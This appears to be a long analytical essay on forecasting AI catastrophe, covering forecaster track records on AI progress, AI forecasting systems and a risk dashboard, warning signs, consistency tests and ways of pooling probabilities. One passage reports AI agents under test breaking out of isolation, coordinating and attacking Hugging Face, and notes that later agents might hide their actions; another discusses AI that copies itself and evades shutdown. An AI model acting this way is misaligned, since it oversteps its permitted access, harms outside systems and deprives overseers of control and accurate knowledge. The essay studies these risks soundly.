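An organiser could ask forecasters about hundreds of unlikely events in other fields, such as coups, dam failures and large earthquakes. Those who did well would have shown they can estimate small probabilities where past cases exist, but it would still be a guess whether they could do so for an event with no past cases.

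### What the 2022 tournament's questions had shown by 2025

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to find out whether short-range accuracy goes with particular views about long-range risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

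| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

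The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both hydrogen and AI, which made them more accurate than the experts about hydrogen and less accurate about AI. The two groups' equal overall scores therefore partly reflect the mix of questions. With more questions about AI and fewer about climate technology, the experts might have scored better.

The other comparisons also give mixed support for relying on track records. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored as low as roughly the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about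 one standard deviation, but there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat extending the trend.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-range risk, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate link. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations. If the correlation between measured accuracy and real skill is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low risk estimates would show up as 0.15, which chance alone could also produce. The noise may be worse than that, because a few surprises, such as fast AI progress and slow climate technology, determined the answers to many questions at once. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link between accuracy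 and either camp's view, but it doesn't show that skill makes no difference. The institute says only that short-range accuracy provides limited evidence so far about whose long-range estimates to believe.

### The record on AI progress

Forecasters also underestimated AI outside the 2022 tournament. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated scores on MATH and other tests, and that the actual results were far into the upper tail of their predictions.

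It happened again in 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of results with several sets of forecasts, including those Todd made as a member of the institute's expert panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
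| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

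Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most other people's, so the typical forecaster was further off. The result in the last row was the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offered $1 million each. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

Some people, mainly the leaders of AI companies, did expect too much. Todd thinks their error was small, since anyone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), however, marks four of its five settled predictions as misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton's that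 radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. But this anonymous tracker deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't representative. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, was also somewhat too fast, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Its revenue forecast for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, though, at $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

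Most of the misses in Todd's table share one cause, the faster progress that began in 2024, so they are less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects 12% after 10% will be badly wrong.

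On AI progress, the assumption that good forecasters stay good has mostly failed. Alexander reports that some experts see nothing unusual in the record. A single event that happens after forecasters gave it a 5% chance does prove little, since one in twenty such events should happen. But forecasters have made the same mistake in three overlapping periods since 2021, and those who had already been surprised could have corrected for it.

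### Why misjudging progress need not mean misjudging danger

Whether superforecasters who underestimated AI also underestimated the danger from it depends on why they thought extinction unlikely. If they took AI for hype, as Peter McCluskey suspected of many in 2022, that reason no longer holds and they should raise their estimates. But high scores on mathematics tests change little if their reason was that killing everyone is very hard even for a powerful AI.

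The expert panel's conditional forecasts suggest how much the speed of progress should matter. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance if progress by 2030 is rapid and 1% if it is slow. A forecaster who agrees with both figures, ignores intermediate speeds, and puts the chance of rapid progress at 10% would estimate the overall risk at 1.4% (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1%). One who puts the chance of rapid progress at 90% would estimate it at 4.6%. Correcting the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 90% would therefore roughly triple the estimate. Even going from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply it by five, less than the eightfold gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' forecasts of extinction in 2022.

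Those experts and superforecasters also seem to have disagreed about more than how fast AI would progress. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, about the 2022 tournament, reports that participants agreed significantly more about what AI would do in the near term than about how dangerous it was.

In at least two cases, a forecaster who correctly predicted AI's capabilities could easily have been wrong about their effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected it to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. In biology, AI matched top virologists on a test years before most experts expected it to, but novices who used AI did no better in the laboratory than those who didn't.

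*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The technical predictions held up, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones didn't. Nardo argues that how AI turns out increasingly depends on politics and the economy, which forecasters can't predict by extending a line on a graph. The chance of a catastrophe depends on both technology and politics, for instance on whether governments would stop a dangerous project in time. So a good record on benchmarks is a stronger reason to trust someone's forecast of how powerful AI will be in 2030 than their estimate of how many people it will kill.

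### AI forecasters

AI systems now rank with superforecasters among the best short-range forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a program guides an ordinary language model through a long research process with searches, tools and helper agents. Alexander asked one such system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and estimated 7%. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is impressive, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right.

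The evidence on accuracy comes from short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which no AI had done before. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, changed position on similar evidence. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

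Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. The benchmark also shows forecasters the current market price on the platform questions, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

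In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) followed up the point about copying. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price the forecaster had seen. None was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price in a separate test. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the comparison between people and machines is fair in that respect, though it rests on 39 people and 57 resolved platform questions.

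ForecastBench's own basic models did much better when given the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by just repeating the price. The best systems do their own research and rely on the price less. But questions about AI catastrophe have no comparable price to start from, because prices on extinction markets are distorted and mostly reflect opinion.

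Other evidence also suggests that AI and human forecasters are roughly equal on short-range questions. On Metaculus, the ten best bots nearly tied with ten professionals in the summer of 2026, although Wilson reports that four of the professionals each beat every bot. None of this evidence tests the assumptions about decades or rare events, because ForecastBench can rank a system within weeks. On AI progress, AI forecasters have made the same mistake as human forecasters.

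AI offers one new way to test forecasts over decades. A researcher could give a model only documents written before 2000, ask it about 2025, and check the answers immediately. In practice, later information is hard to exclude. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had to build a system to detect it leaking into their model's searches, and if a model was trained on recent text, that text already contains the answers to many old questions.

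### The AIRO dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute already uses AI models to forecast catastrophe. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard that updates every week. The dashboard uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with at most one model from each family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard publishes the median, giving each model equal weight.

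The Forecasting Research Institute set the first results beside those of its expert panel:

| Catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: four models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause: four models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause: experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

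The models' forecasts of total risk are higher than the experts', and AI accounts for a larger share of that risk. Judging by the medians, the share by 2050 is about 70% for the models and just under half for the experts. Assuming that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the upper end of each model's forecast range raised the forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%.

The institute argues that these numbers deserve trust because AI forecasting has improved along with other AI abilities and has reached the superforecasters' level on ForecastBench. Models also don't get tired, so they can answer far more questions than people can, over many time horizons, and answer them again whenever the news changes. The institute reasonably presents the dashboard as a supplement to human forecasts. Because models don't tire, they should also give fewer of the careless answers that were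 a problem in the 2022 tournament. The argument from ForecastBench is weaker because, like the argument for trusting superforecasters, it assumes that skill on short-range questions carries over to questions about events decades away, rare events and AI.

Language models have a known fault that could also push these forecasts up. Alur and colleagues found that the models of 2025 hedged towards 50%, for example by answering 60% when the evidence supported 85%. Even a bias too small to notice on ordinary questions can matter at low probabilities. If a model's log-odds are 10% too close to zero, it will give 54.5% instead of 55%, but 0.2% instead of 0.1%, which doubles the risk. Newer models may hedge less. If they still hedge, all four probably err in the same direction, and taking the median doesn't remove a shared error.

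### Whether four models are four opinions

The four models come from two companies, learned from much of the same text and can search the same web, where they can find the 2022 medians, the expert panel's reports and Amodei's 25%. So their forecasts are not independent of each other or of the human forecasts that people compare them with. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, averaging the four forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.4 independent ones. At 0.3, it is equivalent to averaging 2.1. Each company's training could also affect how readily its models predict disaster, and a benchmark about share prices wouldn't reveal that.

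But the four models' forecasts do differ. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5's forecast was 1.5%, far below the other three, which were roughly similar. The highest was GPT-6 Astra's, at 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts average 6%, and since neither is above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%.

Replacing one model can also change a median of four a lot. If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced any of the other three, the headline figure would fall from 6% to between 3% and 4.5%. The institute selects models by their benchmark scores, so new ones will keep replacing old ones, and a product launch alone could halve the published risk. Readers can better judge whether the danger has changed from the separate forecasts of the models included both before and after a replacement.

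Adding many more models isn't an easy solution. Wilson found that in the summer contest on Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 below. The organiser has to pick the good models, which requires a record on similar questions, and no model has such a record for AI catastrophe.

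## Near-term signs and consistency tests

Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction, but forecasters can say in advance which earlier events would change their minds, and it will become clear whether those events happen. Without waiting for any outcome, researchers can also check whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other.

### How far a sign should move a forecast

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. For the two cases to average out at 20%, her forecast if the sign doesn't appear must be

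(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of catastrophe after seeing the sign equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the sign is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Alice's numbers imply that the sign has a 49% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming (0.35 × 0.28/0.20) and a 31.5% chance if not (0.35 × 0.72/0.80), a ratio of 1.56. Her starting odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.56 gives odds of 0.39, which is a probability of 28%.

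A sign is informative if Alice expects it to change her forecast a lot. Her average change is always zero, because the possible rise and the possible fall cancel out once weighted by their chances, so a measure has to count the size of the change and ignore its direction. By that count she expects to move 5.6 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues use the logarithmic score instead, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If p is the current forecast, q the chance of the sign, and p₁ and p₀ the forecasts with and without it, the sign's informativeness is

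q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p),

where D(a, p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)). This is the improvement Alice expects in her score on the catastrophe question once she knows about the sign. It comes to 0.0104. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would improve her score by 0.500, so the sign removes about 2% of her uncertainty.

The same averaging limits how much people with very low forecasts can expect to change them. Someone who says 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise their forecast to 1%.

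### Looking for signs that both sides accept

The Forecasting Research Institute searched for such signs in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, whom it found mainly through its funder and the effective altruism community. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The two sides read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

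The two groups' forecasts of AI catastrophe barely converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible signs, and the institute turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one resolving by about 2030. These are some of the median answers:

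| Sign | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
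| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The first sign did the most to bring the sides together. It named METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or any similar project. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a yes answer would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 30.3, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. A no answer would narrow it to 19.2. Weighted by the pair's combined 22% chance of a yes, the expected gap is 21.7 points, only one point smaller. On the study's logarithmic measure, the sign closes 5.35% of the disagreement.

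The most informative sign for each side was a change of mind among people it already trusted. Participants probably meant that those people would have seen convincing evidence, not that participants would follow them regardless. But these signs only replace one opinion that nobody can check with another. They also don't help the sides agree, since seven of the nine sceptics who answered said that it would make no difference to them if alignment researchers changed their minds.

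Signs from before 2030 may resolve so little of the disagreement because the sides differ mostly about later decades. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's quality of life very poor.

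Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One thought that an argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, especially when its supporters may be attached to it. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who can say that such a thing has never happened before. Both points are fair, but neither is enough to work out how far to lower the concerned group's 20%.

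### Whether people update as they said they would

At least one sign on the study's list seems to have appeared by late 2026. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. This surprised both sides, but neither had expected it to matter much, so by their own account it should hardly change their forecasts.

The METR question is harder to judge. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack is alarming, but a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models can do all three things the question lists, including copying themselves. Globaia, which compiles AI incidents, warns that a later group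 of agents could hide what it had done. If so, a no in 2030 should reassure people less than the concerned participants expected in 2023.

The institute has proposed checking, as its questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update the way they predicted. Early evidence suggests they may not. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet six of them lowered their forecasts during the study, and three of the six attributed the change to growing attention from governments and the public. In the biosecurity survey, the condition about AI and virology was met early, but a later panel's forecast was no higher than the original one.

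People's stated updates can also change when they think a little longer. In one question, concerned participants forecast the chance of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred, the second deadlier than the first. Their median forecast was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When they spent about an hour on a nearly identical version, it was 17%, below their starting point. After that hour, one participant said 90% and another 6%.

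### Signs from expert interviews

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters individually to look for better signs. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events before then that would raise or lower it, and said by how much. The result is a tree in which each branch has its own forecast. The institute wrote 75 questions from these interviews, and eight superforecasters rated how informative the questions were.

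The researchers compared 13 of the questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

The top sign, that AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffectual, removed 6.3% of the average rater's uncertainty. But it is close to being the catastrophe itself, so it would give little warning. "Administrative disempowerment" by 2030 came second, at 3.6%. This would include AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year or preventing 5% of voters from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions, about the success of a project to align superintelligence, removed only 0.28%.

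The questions from the interviews were clearly better than the popular platform questions, but that isn't a hard test, since people choose platform questions because they find them interesting. The ratings are also fragile, because they are averages over only eight people and many of the forecasts behind them were made in under a minute.

Trees may be more useful for comparing how people think. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* mostly compares which events matter to whom. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests going further by putting your own probabilities on the branches of someone else's tree and comparing the total with your direct forecast. If the two are far apart, either the tree leaves something out or you have made a mistake.

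### From fifty deaths to hundreds of millions

A smaller AI disaster can be a sign of greater danger, and forecasts of it can be scored whether or not it happens. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave it 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and even odds that it comes by 2035. Combined with the median expert's 62%, this implies a roughly 15% chance by 2031. They thought the most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

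Such an event would be a weak sign of mass death, judging by the experts' own numbers. An AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also meet the definition of the smaller event. So if the catastrophe has a 2% chance by 2050 and the smaller event has a 62% chance, learning only that at least one smaller event had happened by 2050 should raise the forecast of catastrophe from 2% to 2/62, or 3.2%. An event in the next few years should raise it more, because it would suggest that AI is becoming dangerous sooner than expected.

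Forecasting the larger disaster from the smaller one requires an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. As an illustration, suppose the expected number of AI events that kill more than D people is proportional to D^−a. A 62% chance of at least one event corresponds to about 0.97 expected events. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, or 16.4 million times fifty, so the chance of at least one event that large is

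1 − e^(−0.97 × 16,400,000^−a).

This is 3.4% if a is 0.2, 0.7% if a is 0.3 and 0.02% if a is 0.5, ignoring events that qualify only by doing $100 billion of damage. A modest error in a therefore changes the answer more than a hundredfold, and nobody can estimate a accurately from a few small disasters.

The formula may not apply, because small and large disasters could have different causes. A faulty program that shuts down a power grid stops doing damage when engineers repair it, but an AI that is trying to kill people might not stop. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think the main difficulty in forecasting AI catastrophes is that analysts can't list all the possible ones, let alone put probabilities on them. They propose that teams systematically invent and refine disaster scenarios, and that analysts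 then estimate each one's likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. That should make the list longer, but nobody could check the estimates for the worst scenarios against outcomes.

Counts of smaller incidents are also weak evidence of how bad the worst incident could be. According to Globaia, the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, but by 2025 more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it.

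### Tests that need no outcome

The simplest consistency test is that an event can't be more likely by 2030 than by 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2030 and a 3% chance by 2050, and will bet at those odds using contracts that pay $1 if the catastrophe happens by the given date. A bettor can sell the forecaster the 2030 contract for 5 cents and buy the 2050 contract for 3 cents. If the catastrophe comes by 2030, the two $1 payments cancel. If it comes between 2030 and 2050, the bettor collects $1. The bettor therefore gains at least 2 cents whatever happens, assuming people survive to settle the bets. Philosophers call a guaranteed win like this a Dutch book.

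The contradiction also makes the forecasts less accurate. Changing both answers to 4% improves the total Brier score whatever happens. The score falls from 0.0034 to 0.0032 if there is no catastrophe, from 0.943 to 0.923 if it comes after 2030, and very slightly if it comes sooner. Unusually, the forecaster can improve these forecasts about extinction without knowing anything more about it.

People have failed this test and others like it. Some participants in the 2022 tournament gave an event a higher chance by an earlier date than by a later one, and AI researchers' median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction or disempowerment through AI in general. Forecasts can also pass and still look odd. In mid-2025, the probabilities in Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* rose with each deadline, as they should: 53% by the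 end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. But they imply that if no such incident has happened earlier, the chance of one is 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030, a jump that nothing about AI obviously explains.

Another test is whether a forecaster's estimates for the separate steps towards catastrophe agree with their direct forecast. When one sceptic in the 2023 study estimated the steps, the combined figure was about a hundredth of their direct forecast. The sceptic explained that they had been rounding up, partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and cut the direct forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%, which was still far above the combined figure.

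Forecasts from different panels are harder to compare. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of 18 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be above 85%. The institute's panel implies a roughly 15% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2031. These figures seem to clash, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because the 18 risks overlap and MIT also counts intangible harms.

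The chance of a sign multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that sign can't exceed the overall chance of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of conditional forecasts against this rule and asked participants to fix any that failed. They then dropped six sets that still failed or went unrevised, and seven that implied a catastrophe was certain or impossible if the sign didn't appear. These 13 were only 2% of the sets, but careless answers can easily pass this test by luck.

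Prediction markets can fail the consistency test almost completely. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* uses signs from the interview study, and had only two traders. Its prices implied a 45% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people if developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050, and 13% if they didn't. They also implied a 13% chance if revenue from deep learning (the technology behind modern AI) doubled every two years until 2030, and 5% if it didn't. The overall chance must lie between the two figures in each pair, so it must be exactly 13%. This is possible only if the shutdown is impossible and the revenue growth is certain.

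A forecast should also already include any change the forecaster expects to make to it. Another sceptic in the 2023 study guessed a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant the forecast was too low, so they raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, to 0.0001%.

### Testing AI forecasters

Researchers can test the consistency of AI models much more thoroughly than that of people, because a model can easily answer thousands of related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a set of automatic tests. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and if one event implies another, the second must be at least as likely. The paper connects such tests to scope insensitivity, people's tendency not to adjust their estimates enough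 when the size of an outcome changes. This is a serious fault when a forecaster has to distinguish an event that kills fifty people from one that kills a billion.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures a model's inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against all of its forecasts. Zero profit means the forecasts are consistent. This method can catch contradictions that appear only when several forecasts are combined, which tests of selected pairs would miss. The paper applies it to stock-market forecasts. It also cites work from 2024 that found incoherent probability judgments in language models, and more recent proposals for repairing those judgments.

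The medians on the institute's AI dashboard pass the simplest consistency tests. The forecast probability of an AI catastrophe is higher for each later deadline and never exceeds the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. But these tests are easy to pass, and a single model's answers can contradict each other even when the medians are consistent.

A perfect score on a consistency test is little evidence that the forecasts are right. Someone who answers 0% to every question about deaths from AI is perfectly consistent. So is someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 30% by 2100, or a tenth of each of those numbers. When forecasts fail, the test shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. For example, a forecaster who said 5% by 2030 and 3% by 2050 could become consistent by lowering the first number to 1% or raising the second to 40%.

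## How to combine and adjust the numbers

Forecasts of AI catastrophe may each be internally consistent but differ widely from one another. To get one usable number, a reader has to combine them and then adjust the result for its known faults. Either step can change the answer more than tenfold.

### Three averages of the same five forecasts

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30% (invented figures). Their mean is 8.5%, their median is 2%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 2.1%. The last figure comes from converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability. Averaging the five log-odds and converting back gives the same answer.

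The median and the geometric mean agree here only by chance. If the highest forecaster says 90% instead of 30%, the mean rises to 20.5% and the geometric mean to 3.8%, while the median stays at 2%. If the lowest forecaster says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean falls to 0.5%, while the mean and median barely change.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean of the probabilities rather than the geometric mean of the odds. In a large group no single answer can move the mean far, but one careless answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The mean gives each event a third, but the geometric mean gives each about 32.5%, which adds up to about 97%. An organiser could scale these up to total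 100%, but then the forecast for one event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

A reader of that post replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. The geometric mean also changes sensibly with new evidence. If a discovery doubles everybody's odds, the geometric mean of the odds doubles too, but the odds implied by the mean of the five forecasts above rise by only 73%.

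The median resists careless answers, but it also ignores how extreme a well-informed person's answer is.

A comparison on 847 resolved Metaculus questions covered all three, first with every forecaster weighted equally and then with more weight on recent forecasts. Lower is better in every column, including the last, which shows the logarithmic score without its minus sign.

| Method | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts favoured | Logarithmic penalty, recent forecasts favoured |
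|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric mean, log-odds multiplied by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The geometric mean beat the median, which beat the mean, but favouring recent forecasts helped each method more than switching methods did. Other evidence is weaker. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean with groups of thirty tournament forecasts. Alur and colleagues combined ten AI forecasts on each of 1,610 questions and found almost no difference, with Brier scores of 0.1138 for the median and 0.1140 for the mean.

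None of this evidence tests how to combine forecasts as far apart as 0.1% and 30% for the same event. The Metaculus comparison included no forecasts below 1%, and when all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean rarely differ by more than three percentage points.

With AI forecasters, the choice of average can also matter when a run fails. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) answers each question five times and records a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs say 1%, one failure raises the mean to 10.8% and the geometric mean of the odds to the equivalent of 2.5%, but leaves the median at 1%.

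### Which average suits a decision

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safety measure costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $500 billion. One expert puts the chance of the disaster at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean of the two is 5.05%, so the measure would save an expected $25 billion and is worth buying. The geometric mean is only about 1%, which reduces the expected saving to $5 billion, less than the measure costs. If the second expert lowered their estimate to one in a billion, the expected saving under the geometric mean would fall to about $5 million. Supporters of the mean find this absurd, because if the first expert has an even chance of being right, the disaster has at least a 5% chance whatever the second one says.

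*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that each side can find convincing examples because the correct rule depends on how the forecasts arose. If exactly one forecaster has the right picture of the world and nobody knows which, the correct rule is the mean weighted by each forecaster's chance of being that one. If the forecasters have separate evidence and each reports log-odds twice as large as that evidence justifies, the geometric mean is correct, given a starting probability of 50%. If they report the strength of separate evidence accurately, neither average is correct, and two forecasts of 80% should combine to 94%.

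Tammet and colleagues also simulated using the wrong rule. When the mean was correct, using the geometric mean instead worsened the logarithmic score by only 0.002 bits per question (a bit is the unit when the logarithm has base 2). The difference is larger when people disagree widely about a small probability. For the experts who said 10% and 0.1%, it would be 0.058 bits, about thirty times as much.

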